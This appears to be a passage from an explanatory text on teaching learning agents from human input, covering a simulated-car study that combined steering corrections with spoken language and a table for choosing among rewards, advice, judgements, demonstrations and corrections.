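One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake. In a hypothetical case like this with Λ = 1, the steering gives ΔΦ = −1 and the sentence gives μ = 2. If the wording is clear (σ² = 0.1), the weight on keeping away changes by −0.09 + 1.82 = 1.73, so the steering mistake has little effect. If the wording is vague (σ² = 4), the change is −0.80 + 0.40 = −0.40, and the car learns to put less weight on avoiding the obstacle. The words protect against a steering mistake only if the language model correctly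 assigns them a low variance.

In a driving simulation with a cone and a puddle, a program provided both steering and language input. The error in the learned weights was 0.08 with both and 0.59 with steering alone. Using only the language part of the update worked about as well as using both parts, although the language model still had information about what the steering had changed.

The result changed when fifteen non-experts used a steering wheel and a microphone to teach a simulated car, trying each version in turn. The combination led to lower error than steering alone (*p* = 0.040) or the language-only version (*p* = 0.015), and participants preferred it to both. The simulated sentences had named features the car knew about, but people said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of them. The steering then provided the information that the car could not get from the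 language.

Participants found the combination easier to understand than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use, perhaps because they had to do two things at once. Recording and interpreting a sentence took about three to six seconds, which is fast enough for teaching a preference but much too slow for avoiding a cone in front of the car.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Likely best choice | Reason |
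|---|---|---|
| A program can detect success, and failures are cheap | Programmed reward, perhaps with advice at the start | The reward takes no human effort after someone has written it |
| The adviser knows what to do, and it stays right for several steps | Action advice | Late advice still fits, and one word can cover many steps |
| The adviser can recognise good behaviour but not specify it | Judgements or comparisons | Neither requires the answer |
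| The task is hard to describe, and someone can perform it | Demonstration | It supplies every action, including those nobody could name |
| The agent will face new situations alone | Description of what matters | It applies where no instruction was given |
| The reason for a correction is unclear from the movement | Physical correction with words | Each signal makes up for what the other leaves out |

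Most real tasks fit more than one row, and the best choice changes as the agent learns. An agent learns little from judgements at first, because it is nearly always wrong, and learns most from them when it is right about half the time. Action advice is most valuable at the beginning and becomes redundant once the agent would choose the same action anyway. Instead of using one method for a whole afternoon, a teacher might do better to start with a few demonstrations, name actions while the agent still performs poorly, and judge its attempts towards the end.

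The agent's abilities also limit the choice among advice, rewards and demonstrations. Better-worded instructions can steer a robot only if its policy already has the required skill; otherwise, someone has to retrain it. A language model can learn from a written critique, which carries more detail than a single numerical reward, but a small Q-learning agent cannot process text.

Demonstrations and corrections can also come from different people. In tests on a real robot arm, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* combined demonstrations recorded by experts with corrections typed by ordinary participants. Only the experts needed the skill to move the arm, since the participants just had to say what they wanted it to do differently.
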